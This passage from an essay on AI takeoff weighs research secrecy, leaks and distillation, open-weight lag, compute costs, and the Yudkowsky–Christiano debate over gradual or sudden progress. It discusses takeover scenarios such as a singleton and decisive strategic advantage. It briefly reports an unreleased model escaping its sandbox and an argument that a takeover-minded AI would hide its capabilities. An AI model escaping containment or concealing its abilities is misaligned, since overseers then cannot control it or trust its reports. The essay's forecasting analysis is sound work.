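As evidence, he noted that a programmer could get a database of chess games but nobody sold ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program, and that the projects he saw at AGI conferences had nothing in common. He concluded that if one AI started improving itself, the improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would stay with that AI. He made an exception for abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm, which might be worth selling. But AIs could trade those only if they could already do AI research, and he doubted that the world would have many such AIs before one of them took off.

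The argument leaves out human researchers, who can read about an algorithm and build it into their own system, however that system is designed. The transformer spread this way, and once most companies had adopted it, their designs were more similar.

### The case for keeping quiet

OpenAI started in December 2015 with a promise to share its research, and people soon argued about whether that was wise. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She found disagreement inside the AI safety community as well as outside it, and thought people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

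Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. In the long term, he still favoured openness about safety measures and goals, but he worried that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just when one of them was about to build advanced AI.

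For example, suppose a safety method delays a project by six months. A developer with a year's lead can use the method and still finish first, but if open publication has cut the lead to two months, the developer has to choose between using the method and winning. This is a better argument for secrecy than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't assume that the leader is a small team or has unusually good intentions, though it does assume that the leader would use its lead for safety.

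Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed MIRI, adopted a policy of secrecy in 2018. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to gradient descent, that people could understand and steer. Soares feared that such insights might also make AI more powerful, and he compared two pieces of mathematics to show how hard it is to tell which ones would. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, and publishing it won't make anyone's computer faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning.

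Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely when their work was private, because they didn't have to judge whether an idea was dangerous before telling a colleague. He expected secrecy to hurt recruitment, outside feedback and donations. He conceded that MIRI's ideas would be less dangerous if deep learning was already close to AGI, because they would have little time to influence anyone's capabilities. In late 2020 MIRI gave up most of this work because it had gone too slowly. The work seems to have stayed secret, but it never included an AGI project.

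### Why companies published, and why they stopped

Meanwhile, the companies with the most chips were publishing their methods. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI published its scaling laws. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the computation used, although the company kept the weights private and sold access to the model.

Much of this had to do with hiring. AI researchers came from universities, where careers depend on papers, and many would not work for a company that forbade them to publish. Even Apple, which is famous for secrecy, announced in 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. Another motive, which Bostrom mentions, is that doing original research builds a firm's ability to understand and use other people's research, which economists call "absorptive capacity". Companies also had little to lose by publishing, since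 language models weren't yet earning much money.

The first well-known retreat from openness concerned model weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had described the method from the start, and in August two young researchers from Brown University trained and released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. Withholding the weights had therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

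OpenAI became much more secretive with GPT-4. In its March 2023 technical report, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer, and it published the model's scores on many exams. Sutskever said in an interview that week that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

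Other leading developers have become just as reticent. In the model data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 has a training compute figure, 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the entries for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are blank. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.)

Over the same years, hundreds of millions of people began using these companies' models. The early writers had pictured a project that was either completely secret or completely open, and the ultraintelligent machine I. J. Good described and the seed AI Yudkowsky described had no customers. Scaling required customers and investors, and a company can't sell a model without letting people, including its rivals, find out what the model can do.

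### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning and published charts of accuracy rising with computation, but it did not explain how the training worked. It also hid the model's full written reasoning from users, partly, it said, for competitive advantage.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with a paper describing the model's training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's release 130 days after that of the first closed model with an equal score.

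DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning was fairly simple. It scored each attempt at a problem against the other attempts in the same group, and training encouraged or discouraged the attempt according to that score:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. This calculation replaces the second network that older methods needed to judge how well the model was doing. DeepSeek had published the technique in early 2024, months before o1 appeared, so the company already had a large part of what it needed.

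Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If that is about right, R1 needed a tenth of the computation that o1 did. Several other companies also had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI suggests a "four minute mile" effect, where one developer's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too. OpenAI's charts would have been enough for that. Perhaps the most expensive thing to find out alone is whether a direction is worth funding, and every competitor could see from the charts that this one was.

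OpenAI had the idea to itself for longer than 130 days, though. News reports of a secret project called Q*, widely taken to be an early version of this work, appeared in November 2023, fourteen months before R1. The company could protect its method reasonably well while using it only internally, but not for long once it was selling a product based on it.

Rivals copied the new idea behind o1 faster than they matched GPT-4's large training run. After GPT-4's release, Google took about nine months to announce a model of similar standard, and Anthropic took a year. Matching GPT-4 required a very large cluster, which rivals would still have needed even if they had known how it was trained. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and by the time of o1 the followers already had good models to start from.

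An audience member at the Jane Street debate had suggested something like this, saying that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of interlinked knowledge. Hanson replied that the issue was how many separate insights are important, not when one leaks. If there is only one, a single team may well be the only one to have it at some point, but a team with thirty insights of its own will face rivals with thirty others.

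### The lag today

Anyone can test open-weight models, so they can be used to measure how quickly abilities spread. The usual method is to take the best open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open model on 3 December 2026 and was 93 days behind closed models. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

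Other measurements give somewhat different answers. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a wider gap on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate the gap in cyberattack skills.

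| What the tests cover | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
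| Cyberattack skills | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, which gives a lag of four months. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

Governments care about the cyber figures because the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. Once an open model is released, users can strip out its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests the lag is getting shorter. The Chinese model AISI found strongest, GLM-5.2, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the best closed American models, according to CAISI, the American government's equivalent of AISI.

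All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. If its developer had already been using it privately for three months, the real lag is three months longer.

### How the knowledge gets out

Some of this knowledge is published in papers, which help the leaders as well as the followers. OpenAI can use DeepSeek's techniques, for example. Some of it moves with people, as Hanson said it would. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but many others move to the companies with the most computing power, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders can also work out a method for themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

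Some of what the leading companies know is still secret. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs. If leaks had given them all of the leaders' knowledge, they could skip most of those experiments.

The newest channel is distillation, or training on a better model's output. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own model, R1, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, the trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

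This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument from incompatible designs. R1 and the Qwen models have different architectures and come from different companies, yet distillation transferred a good part of R1's skill to the Qwen models. Text served as the common language he thought would be hard to build. He was right that nobody can paste the parameters of one design into another. He had also remarked that cheap computing makes it easier to share data and have each AI do its own learning, which is more or less what distillation is. He didn't foresee that the data could contain another AI's reasoning.

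It also means that each time a customer uses a company's model, the company gives away outputs that could help train another model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation has limits, because small models absorb less from it and a developer that wants broad reasoning ability still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for only part of a gap that size. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that the company simply applied known methods well.

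AI companies have also lost control of private material through theft and leaks. In January 2026, a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but copies were circulating online within about a week.

### What is still secret in 2026?

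The early expectation of secrecy was wrong about the existence of the leading projects, which is public. They belong to some of the best-known companies, and they need investors, power stations and very large buildings. Even start-ups that publish almost nothing, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, announce that they exist and how much money they have raised. A small group could still be working unnoticed, but none has so far emerged with a system ahead of those from the well-known projects.

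AI companies keep some of their methods secret. A big idea tends to get out within months of the first product that uses it, but data recipes stay secret much longer, even at companies that publish their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. If Patel and Han are right that better data contributed more than better model designs, companies are keeping the more valuable part secret. Hanson was right about insights, and Yudkowsky was right that a firm can keep a secret if it tries. But Yudkowsky expected the secret to be a deep insight, and companies are instead protecting thousands of decisions about which web pages to include in their training data.

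Developers of the leading closed models appear to have kept their weights secret. The evidence is indirect, because a competent thief would not disclose the theft. But a rival that had Claude's weights would have much less reason to collect billions of tokens of Claude's output. Weights are also the only item on this list whose secrecy a company can lose completely in a single incident.

The public can find out what released AI models can do, but the capabilities of unreleased ones are uncertain. Companies advertise what their products can do, outsiders test them, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Outsiders sometimes hear about such a system but can't use it, as with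 the AI co-mathematician that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026. They may also hear about one only after something has gone wrong, as when OpenAI chose to disclose that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox.

These internal models are the closest thing in 2026 to Yudkowsky's basement. Outsiders know where the companies are and roughly how much electricity they use, but only staff know what the newest model can do. Anyone who judges progress by released models learns about the most advanced ones late, and only the companies know how late. Meanwhile, the companies can use the new model to help design the next one.

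## How many actors can build the strongest systems?

The leading AI projects are public, so outsiders can count them, and there are very few. The early picture implied either one winner or an unknown number of builders, because an insight is hard to find but easy to use. If the hardware is already good enough, whoever finds the insight can keep it secret and win before anyone else has started, but if it gets out, anyone with a computer can build an AGI. Most early writers had a single winner in mind. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) repeats a common summary of that case, in which a single project builds a single AI that goes through an intelligence explosion by itself.

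### What it would take to win

Bostrom's term for this outcome is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He saw its ability to end arms races as an advantage, but pointed out that a bad singleton would have no rival state to overtake it.

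One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". The lead this requires depends on the speed of takeoff. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought a lead of only months might be enough. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, the first project finishes while the second is still at the start, but a takeoff lasting decades gives rivals time to copy.

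Kokotajlo argued that a more gradual takeoff could still produce one winner. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, a 3-year lead would be worth about 30 years at the old pace. At 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years would be worth the same. Kokotajlo considered leads in this range sufficient, but the argument fails if leaks speed up as well. He later withdrew his support for the post that made this argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* says that one of its key arguments had an important flaw, so these figures are best taken as an illustration.

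A head start is not enough if the leading team is very small. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, members discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought only a very fast change, preferably one that took the world by surprise, could give a company such an advantage.

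AI companies have grown, so they now need a smaller gain to reach the same $10 trillion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a company of that size would need a 200-fold gain. But its competitors have grown too, a problem that a lone team in a basement did not have.

### The cost of competing

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate counted energy and the value that the hardware lost during training, rather than its full price, because the owner can reuse the chips. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer would need if it could not rent chips.

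Their trend pointed to a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the cost of the most expensive run had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 by July 2026, which would put it at about $400 million. That is about a doubling each year, a little behind the trend. Companies disclose so little about their newest models that the true maximum could be much higher.

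The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for models it released.

| What the money buys | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | About 2016 | Under $1 million |
| GPT-4's final training run | 2023 | $40 million |
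| Most expensive training run | July 2026 | About $400 million |
| Hardware used to train GPT-4, bought outright | 2023 | $800 million |
| Anthropic's model training, whole year | 2025 | $4.1 billion |
| OpenAI's research computing, whole year | 2024 | $5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt data centre, up front | 2026 | $38 billion |
| All of OpenAI's computing, whole year | 2026 | $50 billion |

People are expensive too. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29–49% of development costs for the four models they examined. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with $6.8 billion going to training and serving models and the remaining 30% to staff and everything else. Current counts of research staff are hard to find, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives revenue per employee as roughly $14 million at Anthropic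 and $6.5 million at OpenAI. With revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, each company must have a few thousand employees, though not all are researchers, compared with the eight people who wrote the transformer paper.

### Landlords and tenants

The largest sums come from companies that own data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest of them, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, will together spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would mean they need other sources of money to sustain it.

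OpenAI and Anthropic are leading AI developers but are not among these five companies. They own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Renting lets a company compete at the frontier without raising $38 billion for each gigawatt, but it also makes some developers dependent on their rivals. Anthropic, for example, rents from SpaceX, whose AI division, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), trains competing models.

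Epoch AI estimates that five developers were using fairly similar amounts of computing power in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimated H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
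| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much as the fifth developer, and each of the five had more than OpenAI had a year earlier (about 386,000). No company was close to holding most of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of it and that the five together probably had under half, though it says the top developers' share may grow.

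### Counting the frontier

The count depends on the criterion. A simple criterion is whether a developer had a top-ten model in either of two rankings on Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores for 16–22 November 2026.

| Ranking | First model | Second model | Best from another developer | Tenth model |
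|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1527 (Google) | 1520 (Google) | 1511 (Meta) | 1501 (Anthropic) |
| Building web interfaces | 1824 (Anthropic) | 1819 (Anthropic) | 1769 (Google) | 1743 (OpenAI) |

Five developers qualify: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Alibaba is the doubtful one, since it qualifies only through ninth place for web interfaces.

The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model that leads another by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. In the general ranking, the first model should beat the second 51% of the time and the tenth 54% of the time. In the ranking for web interfaces, the first should beat the tenth 61% of the time. Even Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which is 22nd in the general ranking, should win 44% of its comparisons with the leader.

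Voters may not notice much difference between good models on everyday questions, so these gaps probably understate the differences in ability. The gaps are much wider in Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% there, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 13.9%, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 7.3% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 3.9%.

The Intelligence Index, run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Fable 5.2 ranked first on 17 November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. By that standard there were three leading developers. OpenAI had no model in Arena's general top ten, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating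 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Three companies each led a ranking in the same month.

Three to five is a fair estimate of how many actors can build the strongest systems in late 2026. A wider group that includes SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek is behind them, but how far behind depends on the test. For example, the gap between closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis switched most of its index to private questions in October.

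### Chips, memory and electricity

All of these developers depend on a supply chain with even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced designs, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three companies make almost all the fast memory that sits next to the processor.

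The main bottleneck in AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit), rather than the processors themselves, limited production in 2025. By May 2026, memory accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

Chip design looks like the weakest of these chokepoints. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. But Google's chips still need TSMC and the same memory makers, so a second designer adds competition in design but not in manufacturing.

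Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a model. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Getting that much power in one place quickly is harder than paying for it. OpenAI went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. A latecomer with unlimited money would still have to wait for grid connections, turbines and chips that others had ordered first.

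These limits protect the leading group from newcomers, but they also restrain its members. One developer can't suddenly buy ten times as many chips, because the factories to make them don't exist. A supplier also has a reason to keep several customers in business, since a single buyer could dictate the price.

### Does scale concentrate power?

Scale concentrates power more than a key insight would, because an insight can leak. If AGI needed only the right program, thousands of groups could run it once it was published. As things stand, a group that knows every published method still needs billions of dollars to build the strongest systems, and companies that already have customers can raise that money most easily. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

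Revenue pays for chips, which produce better AI models, which bring in more revenue. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled competition between two economies to explore when this feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. The model tracks separate gaps in the quality of the technology, how widely each side uses it, and hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses DeepSeek to explain why the distinction matters, because a more efficient training method can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in data centres. This seems right to me about hardware, and it is the best reason to doubt that cheap copies of a frontier model make their owners equal to its developer.

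The record of 2026 favours the opposite reading, that close competition prevents any one company from winning. Companies have taken real leads, but only briefly. In January, The Decoder reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of one another on the Intelligence Index. By June, Anthropic led by nearly five points, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers in early September, and in late October Google's best model was still eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, Google was back in third place with a model that scored ten points higher.

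Last year's AI abilities also become cheap quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. *The Price of Progress* estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. At Roodman's rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year.

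Falling prices are weaker evidence against a single winner than changes in the lead are. Lower prices spread abilities that the leader already has, and the leader gets the same savings across a much larger stock of chips. Someone trying to dominate the world would rely on having the newest system and running many copies of it. Changes in the lead are direct evidence about who has the newest system, although they cover only models that companies have released.

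So far, only a few companies have had the scale to build the strongest systems, and none of them dominates. A government could still change this by bringing them under one authority, which is much easier with five companies whose data centres are easy to find than with five hundred hidden ones. Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. Under Bostrom's definition, companies under a single authority could count as a singleton even if they kept their separate names and goals.

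The other way is for progress to speed up so much that a short lead becomes a long one. A two-month lead matters little when the next model takes six months to build. But if AI made the leader's research ten times as fast, and rivals could not use the same AI, the leader could do in two months what now takes twenty.

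## Have capabilities grown gradually or in jumps?

A two-month lead could decide the race only if AI progress became much faster than it is today, and Yudkowsky expected it to. In December 2008 he predicted the "foom" that he and Hanson argued about, in which one AI's abilities would suddenly shoot up in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. That AI would become far more intelligent than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including nanotechnology.

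### From weak to overwhelming in weeks

The cause would be recursive self-improvement, the loop of redesign he had described for his seed AI. If somebody asks an AI to find a better way to store and retrieve memories, that is an ordinary programming problem. But if the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better mind. Scientists have built up knowledge and better ways of getting it, but they can't redesign their brains, which have stayed much the same.

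In his published exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained the difference with a bond. An owner who spends the interest each year gains a steady amount, y = mt. An owner who reinvests it has dy/dt = my, so the money grows exponentially. He thought human progress was already roughly exponential with unchanging brains, so he expected steeper growth once the brains improved too. The other possibility was that self-improvement would fizzle out, as it had in Eurisko. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that a smooth climb between these extremes would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow possibility he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

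A reader objected that the bond equation has no keyhole, because m can take any value. A slightly more general equation, dy/dt = m·y^a, shows how wide the keyhole is. When a is 1, every doubling of y takes the same time. Successive doublings get faster if a is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The times below are how long y takes to rise a thousandfold if the first doubling takes a year.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Time for a 1,000-fold rise |
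|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7.5 years |
| 2.0 | 2 years |

None of the first three would seem like a fizzle or an explosion to someone living through it, so the keyhole is wider than Yudkowsky suggested. But if the first doubling takes a day, even the slowest of the three is over in two weeks. The speed depends on m as much as on a, and the argument about feedback doesn't determine m.

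Yudkowsky expected fast progress because processors are fast. A processor that takes two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason for the number of steps an AI needs to progress to fall in that range. This is plausible for pure thought, but an AI that needs new chips or the result of a month-long training run has to wait for them.

Yudkowsky was less committed to a takeoff within weeks than the slogan suggests, and wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

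Usefully for anyone who wants to check the theory, he also listed some things that should not happen if he was right:

- An AI that modifies itself climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that does little to modify itself up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, and it simply goes on getting smarter at a smooth pace.
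- A large population of specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy speeds up together, although no single AI can do everything people do. (This was his best guess at Hanson's view.)

He accepted that programmers might smoothly improve an AI up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely, and said it would count somewhat against his view if it happened.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

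By 2018 Paul Christiano had taken over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson. In his post "Takeoff Speeds", he proposed a test that doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year, while doubling in four years takes 19% a year. His "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

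His main argument was that before anyone can build an impressive machine, somebody can usually build a slightly worse one, which is still quite useful. He also argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, and will already have sped up research somewhat by the time the better one arrives.

In an online exchange in late 2021, Yudkowsky argued that a machine could be nearly finished and still almost useless. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than enlarging someone else's earlier, weaker one. He also doubted that a useful AI would show up in economic statistics in time. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, and an AI that planned to take over would have good reason to hide its capabilities. These last points are mainly objections to Christiano's test. If Yudkowsky was right about them, AI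 could improve smoothly for years without any warning sign in world output.

Yudkowsky and Christiano again spent much of their debate on chimpanzees. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the roughly seven million years since humans and chimpanzees separated with the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. If AI followed the same path, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level before the economy had time to react.

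Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for engineering ability. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science or technology, so those abilities stayed undeveloped until a small change made them useful. AI companies, he argued, constantly look for useful abilities and would exploit an easy improvement as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky countered that chimpanzees cannot build reactors because their minds are not general, and that humans became able to build them with brains selected for chipping flint and outwitting each other. He took this to mean that a small change in design can make many skills possible at once.

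Christiano's reply has fared better so far. Companies have sold every generation of language model since GPT-3, including ones that made frequent mistakes, and customers have found uses for them. But Yudkowsky's point about generality also has some support. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could also translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

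Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, since both expected fairly ordinary progress in the near term. Christiano offered a bet on economic growth, giving a 25% chance that it would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before the world was about to end.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, offered a more practical test. Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put it at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano calculated how much each result should change the weight people give to their opinions. If an AI won gold, the weight of Yudkowsky's opinion relative to Christiano's should double, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability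 (0.16 ÷ 0.08). If no AI did, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Christiano later added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would be reasonable to adjust the weights by less.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model without entering. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42. The researcher who announced this score had been asked in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics. He predicted that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic, according to his announcement, reproduced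 in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

So Yudkowsky's forecast was better, despite minor disputes about the exact terms. It is less clear that the result supports sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. Neither model solved the sixth, which was much harder. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and that forecast looks reasonable. He had been too pessimistic about mathematics, but progress could be faster than he expected and still be gradual.

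### What the trend lines show

The best-known long-run measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and scores each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon does not mean the model works for five hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

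METR's revised *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The best model on the chart at the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. After another year, this would grow to about 18 hours at the slower rate or 35 at the faster one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that her forecasts from a month earlier for AI's software engineering abilities already felt much too conservative.

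Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so it can compare models that took different tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November 2026. Epoch AI had reported in late 2025 that the best score was rising nearly twice as fast as before April 2024. On both measures, progress has been fairly smooth and has sped up. Neither shows anything like a rise from unimpressive to overwhelming within weeks.

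Both measures are now running short of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

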